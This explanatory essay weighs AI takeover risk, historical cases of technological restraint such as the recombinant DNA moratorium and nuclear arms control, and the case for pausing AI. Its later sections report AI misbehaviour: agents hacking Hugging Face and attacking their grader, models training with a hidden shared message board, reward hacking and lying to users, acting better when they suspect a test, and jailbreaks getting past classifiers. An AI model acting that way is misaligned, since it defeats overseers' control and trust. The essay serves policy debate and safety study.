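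On the cultural account, AI is still dangerous, but the total amount of work that AIs do matters more than the cleverness of any one system. So do their legal rights, money and access to important jobs, which people can grant or withhold. Grace expects that if AIs earn no wages and own nothing, they will gain power more slowly, and people will have longer to learn how to deal with attempts to grab it. The economist Robin Hanson expects law and social incentives to keep protecting humans. Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that Hanson takes too much for granted, since such protections may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. Rules about what AIs may own or run would have to be in force well before then.

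States and large corporations offer a more hopeful precedent. Geoffrey Hinton has pointed to the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, replies that states and corporations can do things no individual could, including starting a war, and that people have mostly managed to steer both to their own benefit. Grace adds that much of the usual argument for AI catastrophe could also be made about corporations, which seek power and pursue goals that differ from the public's. Corporations cause real harm, but few people expect them to end humanity.

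The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who need wages, fear prison and sometimes report their employers to the police, and that no corporation can outthink the whole society around it. Grace fairly responds that anyone who relies on these differences should include them in the argument, which isn't hard to do.

Bowkis identifies a more serious limit, which is that people have controlled powerful organisations only by getting similarly powerful ones to act against them, as when states impose sanctions on each other or the European Union regulates social media companies. The equivalent for AI would be to set one system against another, as in a method called debate. Two AI models argue before a human judge, in the hope that exposing an opponent's lie is easier than deceiving the judge. Bowkis grants that humans may be unable to judge a debate between sufficiently powerful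 models. The models might also cooperate against the judge. The precedent therefore shows that people can control something stronger than any one of them if they have strong allies they can trust.

### Ants, wolves and bees

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans also often use this kind of comparison. They say "we don't trade with ants," meaning that ants have nothing to offer that humans couldn't take. Grace (2023) thinks ants could offer useful services, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops, finding leaks inside walls, or leaving a house before its owner poisons them. Humans can't get most of these services by force.

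Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, so $5 a day might be an attractive wage. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a colony that size could carry off about 70 g a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Both sides could gain from the deal, but people can't explain it to the ants, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise. AI systems can already talk to people, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply to trade between AI and people.

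Being able to communicate with AIs helps people only while they have something to trade. Grace accepts that AIs may eventually do everything humans can, which would leave people less useful to AIs than ants could be to humans. Working horses understood commands and got food and shelter for their labour, but farmers kept far fewer of them once they had tractors. People could still offer to stay out of the way, the easiest service on Grace's list to provide. This would be worth something to an AI that wanted to avoid a fight, but much less to one that wanted the land and electricity people depend on.

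Species with different interests often live side by side. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and catch rodents, which seem to be easier prey when the monkeys are around. Humans protect bees because crops need pollinating, avoid jellyfish because that takes less effort than exterminating them, and ignore most plankton. An optimist can argue that greater ability makes both peaceful and violent options easier, so an AI's power alone does not make it more likely to attack.

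Counting peaceful relationships makes humans' record with other species look better than it is, because most species have never had anything humans wanted. Species that lived where people wanted to farm or log have done much worse, usually without anyone intending them harm. A very capable AI with large projects might need a lot of land, energy and materials, which would put humans in the same position as those species.

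*Are We Their Chimps?*, a forum post, uses the same comparison to make a hopeful prediction: a sufficiently capable AI would identify with humans as its precursors, somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees, and shared memories would strengthen the bond. But chimpanzees are endangered even though many people feel close to them. Carlsmith gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzlies and often said he loved them. In 2003, a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The weaker side's affection is not evidence that the stronger side returns it. However, people can try to train an AI to care about them, while Treadwell had no way to do this with a bear.

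### What happened to the mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in two small areas of central Africa, the Virunga volcanoes and the forest around Bwindi in Uganda. In 1960 the zoologist George Schaller estimated that the Virungas held about 450. At the end of the 1960s Rwanda removed roughly 100 square kilometres from its gorilla park, largely to grow pyrethrum, a flower used to make insecticide. Farmers needed land, and poachers killed gorillas to sell their body parts or capture their young. By 1981 a census found only about 250 in the Virungas.

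Then governments and conservation groups put more effort into keeping gorillas alive, partly because tourists would pay to see them. Rangers removed snares and vets treated injured animals in the wild. The Virunga population reached 604 in a survey completed in 2016, and a count at Bwindi two years later found 459, for a total of 1,063. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

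Within the Virungas, the biologist Martha Robbins and colleagues compared gorillas that were used to people, and so could receive daily monitoring and veterinary care, with gorillas that had only ordinary protection such as patrols. Between 1967 and 2008 the first group grew by 4.1% a year, while the second shrank by 0.7% a year.

Gorillas were no more intelligent in 2016 than in 1981, and humans had, if anything, become more powerful. The gorillas recovered because humans wanted different things from them. This suggests that a weaker species' fate doesn't depend only on the difference in ability.

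This example is not very comforting, however, because the recovery gave the gorillas safety but no control. About a thousand gorillas live in patches of forest whose borders humans drew, and a government that needed the land badly enough could redraw them. Russell's problem concerns autonomy as well as survival. People in the same position under a well-meaning AI might be healthy and numerous but have no way to object if its plans changed.

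### What people can do that gorillas could not

Gorillas did not design humans, foresee them or choose when they would appear. If humans had evolved a hundred thousand years later, gorillas would have had that much longer in the forest, but the delay could only have postponed their fate, because they would have been no better prepared.

People differ from gorillas on all three counts. As Carlsmith says of the comparison with aliens, "we get to build the aliens in question." Developers choose what to train an AI on, what to reward and when to stop. People have also foreseen the problem and still have some influence over when it arrives. But Ngo thinks existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate, and competition limits anyone's freedom to wait. Even so, partial influence over the stronger party's aims is more than gorillas ever had, and judging by the Virunga numbers, those aims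 seem to matter a great deal.

Someone might reply that a short delay can't help humans if they will still be outmatched when it ends. If they can't control a superintelligence in 2030, they won't be able to control the same system in 2031. Russell's word "forever" strengthens this objection, because even a 1% chance of losing control each year would leave only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of keeping it for a century. An extra year at the start would hardly change that.

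The reply is right about a contest of strength, but the outcome also depends on whether one happens. Let *q* be the chance that a far more capable AI has aims under which people do well, and *r* the chance that people could restrain one without such aims. The chance of a good outcome is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. Pessimists who argue from the fate of less capable species think *r* is close to zero. If *r* is zero, the chance of a good outcome is *q*. A delay that raised *q* from 50% to 60% would then make a good outcome ten percentage points more likely, even though people would be just as outmatched as before. A delay in which nobody learned anything about shaping an AI's aims would not change *q*.

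*r* is not necessarily zero for the first AIs that surpass people, either. Ngo thinks that whether misaligned AIs gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate. A slowdown directly reduces the speed of development and could allow time to work on the other three. This helps most while AIs are only moderately more capable than people, and relying on it would be rash once the gap resembles the one between humans and gorillas.

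The sparrows in Bostrom's fable struggled to learn how to tame an owl because they had none to practise on. People learned a good deal about computers before anyone had built one, so research without the finished thing is possible, but it is slow. AI developers are better placed than the sparrows, because today's models are capable enough to study and still weak enough to restrain. The value of a delay therefore depends partly on when it begins. If it had begun before there were any useful models, researchers would have had nothing to practise on. If it began after an AI had escaped human control, it would be too late. Lessons from today's models may also fail to hold for more capable ones.

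Ngo retells another of Russell's stories, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth sometime in the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but it would still make sense to put a lot of effort into making the landing go well. If governments ignored the message, humanity would be as unprepared as if it had never received one. Delaying the landing by ten years would give people ten more years to prepare, but they could also spend those years ignoring the message.

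Russell also considers an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the time needed to find a solution can't be known in advance. The same uncertainty makes it hard to dismiss a short delay to AI as useless. If the necessary work takes thirty years, one more year will probably not be enough, but if it takes slightly longer than the time available, one more year could change the outcome.

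Alan Turing warned an audience in Manchester in 1951 that they should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 2022, Russell found that AI researchers still seldom asked what would happen if they succeeded.

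## Have societies held back powerful technologies before?

A slowdown in AI can help only if people can carry it out. The founders of Mechanize think people can give up a technology only if it has a close substitute or its benefits take a long time to arrive. Eight well-known attempts at restraint partly support this claim. But it doesn't explain two of them very well: a pause that worked and a weapon that most countries chose not to build.

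### A pause that scientists organised

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a tumour virus when a colleague warned him that tumour genes might put laboratory workers at risk if they got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is common in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that he and other leading scientists published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers to stop this work until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

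According to *Trust in Science*, the letter asked for a stop to only two kinds of experiment: putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, and joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The participants wanted to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They realised they could engineer bacteria that would hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US guidelines of July 1976 required such bacteria for some experiments, with an expected survival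 rate of one in 100 million.

The pause lasted about seven months and left behind safer methods and a set of rules. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, could withhold money from anyone who broke them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, add that private companies followed the rules voluntarily, and judge that the early fears were greatly overstated. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop together and use the time well, but it doesn't show whether they would have stayed stopped for ten years if the danger had been real.

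Some scientists resented even a short delay. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting that safety precautions would slow the effort to control cancer and that researchers should accept some risk.

### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has since shown that they cloned a person. This restraint did not need a binding world treaty. UNESCO's bioethics committee was still calling for a ban in 2015, and *The global governance of human cloning* notes that some members of its sister committee had called a ban "premature" a few years earlier.

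Germline editing changes DNA that a person's children will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, and China imprisoned him. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 banned such editing by law and four by guidelines. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

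Restraint on editing human embryos may be weakening as the methods improve. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June 2026 that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York startup, Origin Genomics, that hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If the restraint rests on safety worries, it may not last once those worries are resolved.

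### Nuclear power and CFCs

The United States largely stopped building nuclear power stations without anyone deciding to. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a plant was half built, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the country has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia and started in 2013.

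Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote that study, estimates the money and lives lost as a result. Americans use about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of it came from nuclear plants instead of coal, at $20 less per megawatt-hour, they would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would also prevent some 20,000 early deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 and save little money. The $20 figure depends on construction costs roughly as low as South Korea's, which are much lower than American builders have achieved, so the financial estimate is less certain than the estimate of deaths prevented.

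Americans benefited less from the delay in nuclear power than biologists did from theirs. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that engineers learned less about building plants cheaply and safely because they built fewer of them. Countries building nuclear plants today still use designs from before 1970.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, and scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century. Cheating was possible but could be detected. In 2018 researchers measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They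 later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

In 1987, manufacturers had few replacements ready for the main uses of CFCs, but the prospect of limits gave them a reason to develop some. This supports Drago's argument, based on renewable energy, that people can deliberately create substitutes, so the lack of a substitute today doesn't rule out restraint.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

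In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published in 2023, puts the number at about ten, and the usual list has nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's forecast assumed those efforts would fail, so the lower number is consistent with their having worked and doesn't show that he was wrong.

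Many more countries could have built nuclear weapons than did. Matthijs Maas writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The countries that already had nuclear weapons showed much less restraint and went on to build tens of thousands.

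Biological weapons are the worst example of a country signing a ban and then breaking it. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

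The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, partly because a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from a legitimate one. Imperiale and Casadevall still call it a success, since 188 states have joined and there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first fifty years. But the absence of attacks is weak evidence that the treaty stopped anyone from preparing for one. Biological weapons also act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, so generals had reasons besides the treaty not to use them.

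### Two attempts to keep a technology from spreading

From 1774 to 1843 Britain restricted the export of industrial machinery, beginning with textile machines. For much of that time it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 with the designs in his head and was soon running a water-powered cotton mill in Rhode Island. Others smuggled drawings and parts to the Continent.

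The United States did no better with strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so well that even governments can't read them. It treated such software as a munition and restricted its export. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but left the government a way to listen in. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet, and that the government prosecuted developers. But in the best-known case, investigators pursued Philip Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, for three years and dropped the matter in 1996 without charging him. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the export limits.

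### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who held back what, and for how long | Substitute | Advantage forgone | How visible cheating was | What the delay achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists stopped two kinds of experiment for about seven months | None | Months of promising research | Fairly visible in a small field with one main funder | Safety rules and weakened bacteria |
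| Cloning and germline editing | Governments and scientists, for decades | Embryo screening, for many inherited diseases | Small so far, and slow to arrive | Hard to see before a birth | Time to improve the methods and debate their use |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, allies and states' own choices limited their spread from the 1960s | None, except an ally's protection | Very large | Fairly visible, since tests and fuel plants leave traces | About ten nuclear powers |
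| US nuclear power | Regulators and protesters, mainly from 1978 to 2013 | Coal and gas | Perhaps $16 billion and thousands of lives a year | Obvious | Fewer plants, but slower learning |
| CFCs | Governments, since 1987 | Developed as the limits came in | Small | Measurable in the air | A recovering ozone layer |
| Biological weapons | Governments, since 1975 | Other weapons | Doubtful | Very hard to see | A strong taboo, but a secret Soviet programme |
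| Strong encryption | US government, in the 1990s | Weaker encryption | Large for users | Very hard to see | A few years at most |
| Industrial machinery | Britain, 1774–1843 | Hand work and older machines | Large for rival countries | Hard to see | Some delay, but rivals industrialised |

### Does restraint need a substitute or a slow payoff?

Mechanize's rule fits five of the eight cases reasonably well. Nuclear power and CFCs had substitutes, cloning and germline editing would take generations to strengthen a country, and encryption and machinery offered quick advantages that people refused to give up. Biological weapons also fit if other weapons count as substitutes.

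The rule needs some qualification even here. Coal was a poor substitute for nuclear power if Heninger's estimate of 20,000 deaths a year is anywhere near right, yet Americans put up with it for decades. A substitute makes restraint easier, but it doesn't stop a government that expects to get away with cheating. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

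The restrictions on encryption and machinery could also have failed for reasons other than the size of the advantage. In both cases, one country acted alone to keep others from getting a technology that already existed, and one person could carry it across a border. Any of these facts could explain the failure. AI Impacts thinks preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because people copying it have working designs to follow and can already see the benefits.

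On that view, nuclear weapons should have spread widely, because they had no substitute, they gave an immediate advantage, and their designs existed. The rule holds for the world as a whole, since nobody prevented the first bomb and the nuclear powers have kept theirs. But it predicts poorly what individual countries do, since most gave up a weapon that would have transformed their military position.

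American nuclear weapons protected Japan and West Germany, so a defender of the rule could fairly say that those two countries had a substitute. It is harder to say this of Sweden, which was in no alliance and ended its programme in the 1960s, or of South Africa, which had no such protector. If every reason for refraining counts as a substitute, Drago is right that the rule is unfalsifiable. Cost, pressure from stronger states, treaties and domestic politics together seem able to outweigh even a very large advantage for most countries, though they have not done so for all.

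The recombinant DNA moratorium is consistent with the rule, because biologists gave nothing up permanently and Mechanize's founders accept that people can delay a technology. But a rule that allows for delays is little help in judging a pause. The biologists stopped even though they had no substitute and could expect important results within a few years. It helped that they all stopped at once, had agreed on a next step, and had no products to sell yet.

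It also matters who receives the advantage, which the rule leaves out. Korzekwa gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but no company could collect more than a small fraction of those benefits. Nuclear power would also save lives, but power companies wouldn't be paid for that. A technology worth a trillion dollars to society may therefore be worth only a few billion to anyone who could build it. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation.

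### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Eight famous cases can't show how often restraint works. Maas argues that people tend to underestimate how often it does, because they remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. Few people have heard of the ten-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Historians may also assume that a technology was abandoned because it could never have worked, when the real reason was that officials worried about the risk or lost a bureaucratic fight.

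People looking for examples of restraint can just as easily make the opposite mistake and include technologies that were simply bad. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much further analysis. The published list includes the electric car, which Maas says lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range, which might explain the decline on their own. Grace lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the valuable technologies that people have slowed, but adds that perhaps they "just aren't useful".

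Other technologies were delayed without anyone intending to restrain them. English inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Such cases are evidence that the economic incentive to develop a valuable invention can be surprisingly weak. They don't show that a government can hold back a technology when companies have a strong incentive to develop it.

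AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to exclude useless inventions by counting only cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot and held back because of harm to others. But its researchers brainstorm candidates and then choose promising ones, so their cases show that restraint is possible, but they don't show how likely it is. The project lists CFCs as a plausible case but has not investigated them. AI Impacts also cautions that most of the evidence concerns pauses of around fifty years. This tells us little about a permanent ban on superintelligence, but fifty years is far longer than any pause AI companies are discussing.

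### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has partial substitutes. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes developing powerful AI tools but not systems that combine all three of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He expects such tools to transform medicine and speed up science. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would give up much less of AI's benefits than a ban on all AI. But a military commander or chief executive who expects superintelligence to beat every tool won't see tools as a substitute.

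The advantage from AI also looks large and quick, and its developers can keep a good part of it. Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. AI Impacts objected in 2023 that policymakers can't know whether the promised gains will arrive, because they have heard similar hype about other technologies. That objection is much weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. On substitutes and advantage, frontier AI is closest to nuclear weapons, and Mechanize's founders are right to treat it as hard to hold back.

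Cheating on a limit on AI training would be easier to detect than cheating in a germ laboratory, but harder than at a nuclear power station. Anyone can recognise a reactor early in its construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. The chips are easier to track because only a handful of companies make them. Developers need this rare and expensive equipment to train a model, much as a bomb-maker needs enriched uranium, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy, like encryption software. The precedents therefore favour limiting the training of new models over trying to contain them afterwards.

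The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging precedent because the researchers themselves raised the alarm, as AI company employees did in July 2026. But Berg's colleagues depended on public grants, and the agency that funded them could enforce the rules, whereas AI researchers work for companies that earn money from each new model. Maas finds that countries and institutions have held back on their own more readily when a technology needed years of uncertain work before it produced anything profitable to sell, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike of AI has grown since then, but AI companies' revenue has grown too.

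The American experience with nuclear power may not apply to AI. Building fewer power stations slowed progress in reactor design, but an AI company can keep improving a model it never releases. Limits on selling AI might therefore slow its development much less than limits on building reactors slowed reactor development.

Frontier AI differs from all eight cases in some respects. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that stops most of them removes most of the danger. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case stopping nine developers out of ten would not be enough, although it could still delay the danger. Cheating could also bring an advantage faster. A company that secretly improved its AI for a year could use it to speed up the next year's research, whereas a government that secretly made anthrax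 for a year gained only that year's supply. Unlike the earlier technologies, AI systems may themselves try to get around the rules. AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers without permission, so a limit on AI would have to constrain the systems as well as the people who build them.

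## What would the extra time be used for, and when is it worth most?

The recombinant DNA moratorium lowered risks only because biologists used the time to make their experiments safer. Amodei thinks the idea of pausing AI in 2023 failed on this point, because nobody had a good answer when asked what developers would do with the extra time.

### Proposed uses

Most proposals put alignment research first. Researchers would study why models cheat, deceive people or ignore instructions, and change the training that causes these behaviors. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it, would help them check whether a model that behaves well also has the goals its developers intended. If this work succeeds, the AI that is eventually built is less likely to turn against people, however capable it is.

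A slowdown could also free the chips that such research needs. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would require companies to publish their results and most of their code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then share the benefit with competitors that had used none of their own compute. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it.

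Testing lowers risk by helping people decide when to continue. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates work that makes a system safer from work that reveals how safe it already is. Developers could restart early if the test results were good, and would have a reason to wait longer than planned if they were bad. Testing lowers risk in this way only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can examine the company's training process as well as its finished models.

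Companies could also use the time to stop other people from stealing or misusing their models. Karnofsky (2023) warned in *We're not ready* that information security was not good enough for models that could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody could fix it quickly. A thief could keep improving a stolen model, so one that seemed harmless when it was stolen might become dangerous later.

Better defences won't remove every danger, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their draft treaty to halt AI development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think people may eventually secure every important computer system, but they expect AI that can attack those systems to come first. A delay could shorten the dangerous period in between. It would help less against biological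 weapons, which may stay cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against however long people prepare.

Legislators could use the time to write rules, hire inspectors and decide who should control the most powerful systems. This would lower risk by giving someone the authority to stop a company that neglects safety. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if alignment turns out to be easy. Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use AI. Rules that the public has debated and accepted are more likely to survive a change of government, although deliberation doesn't make a model safer.

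### Does safety research need better models?

Legislators can write laws without a more capable AI system to study, but alignment researchers may need one to make progress. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made an influential argument against pausing on this basis. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, watch what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well, so there would have been little left to correct.

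Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments instead. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose counted as real progress methods that came from work on language models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer when comparing its outputs. Belrose expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodox because nobody could test them.

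The years before 2020 are good evidence that theory alone achieves little, but a poor guide to a pause in 2023 or later. Researchers in a pause would still have the models they had already built, which researchers in 2015 did not have. The field was also much smaller then. MIRI's failure could even be a sign that alignment is very hard, which would be a reason to want more time. Training a model to give answers people like also doesn't guarantee that it has the goals they want.

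Amodei agrees with Belrose that safety research needs capable models. In 2023, models couldn't act coherently as agents, do much deception, or carry out serious cyberattacks. Amodei says that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about how AI goes wrong. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

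Amodei thinks this has become urgent because capability is growing faster than control. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did little economic damage. But he worries that within 6–12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

So Belrose's 2023 argument counts against a pause in 2026 only if researchers have already learned most of what they can from current models. They could test this by applying safety methods developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next. If the methods kept working, a year spent with today's models would be valuable, but if they failed with each new generation, researchers would do better to save the time for more capable models.

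### Results from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Anthropic reported a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The company trained separate AI systems to screen questions and answers. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The screening added about 24% to the cost of running the model but hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system, and four people got through all eight levels of the challenge within a week.

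In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported trying to change how models behave when nobody is trying to trick them. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting. They tested both in more than 180 situations where a model could secretly break a rule or hide something from its user. The share of tests in which the models did so fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

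That is a large improvement, but the models also became more likely to note in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. Further experiments showed that this awareness made them behave better, so part of the improvement might disappear when a model believes nobody is watching. Researchers found both the problem and the partial solution by studying fairly capable models, as Belrose and Amodei would expect. They could hardly have learned how a model behaves when it suspects a test from one as weak as GPT-3.

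Developers have had less success against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in an unintended way without doing the task properly. Late in 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that models still did this, and still lied to users, despite their developers' best efforts. In 2026, the agents that hacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the program that was grading them. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to a message board they shared, and discovered this only after the hack. Finding the message board required closer inspection rather than a scientific breakthrough, and staff would have more time for that inspection on a slower schedule.

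Many plans for a short pause assume that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic published a direct measurement of how well AI can do such research. The task was to find ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers reached 23% after a week. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then reached 97% in about 800 combined hours, at a cost of around $18,000.

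The copies did much better than the people, but the task suited them because a computer could score each attempt. Some copies found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as ignoring the weaker model. When Anthropic tried the copies' best method on one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research that has a clear numerical target, but weak evidence about problems where people can't easily recognise a right answer.

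Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on AI to solve alignment. The first AI systems able to do the research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them adds to the risk that the research is supposed to remove. Developers would also have to be able to trust the systems, or find a way to get useful work out of ones they don't trust.

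### The case for waiting

The AI Futures Project argued in August 2026 that extra time is worth most late in the takeoff period, when AI is close to outperforming top experts. Moving too fast is more dangerous at that stage, it said, and people would have more capable AI to help with alignment and government. It saw a fixed limit on research compute as flawed because most of the time gained would come earlier, while AI was still relatively weak.

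Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion, that developers should often move quickly until they have a system capable of artificial general intelligence, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This depends heavily on his assumption that safety research goes fastest just after the first such systems exist, which nobody can check until then.

The preference for late delay makes most sense if people can pause only for a limited time in total. *AI pause* (Grace, 2026) describes this as having a certain amount of "pausing credit", so a month used now can't be used later. A commenter replied that the limit is real for a country acting alone, because it can pause only until its rivals catch up. But if all the leading countries paused together, there would be no obvious reason for the time to run out after a few months.

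Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks it is too early to pause. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives AI around a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. On that forecast, a one-year pause in 2027 would probably end long before the most dangerous stage. The podcast's subtitle suggests another problem with pausing now, which is that people "still won't understand what's at stake."

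### The case for pausing now

Grace doubts that people could wait for the best moment and then stop. A pause takes time to arrange, and AI would keep getting more capable in the meantime. Developers can't tell exactly how dangerous their newest models are, so by the time they were confident a model was dangerous, it would be very late to start arranging a pause. Scher and colleagues add that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, restricting training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run the model, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

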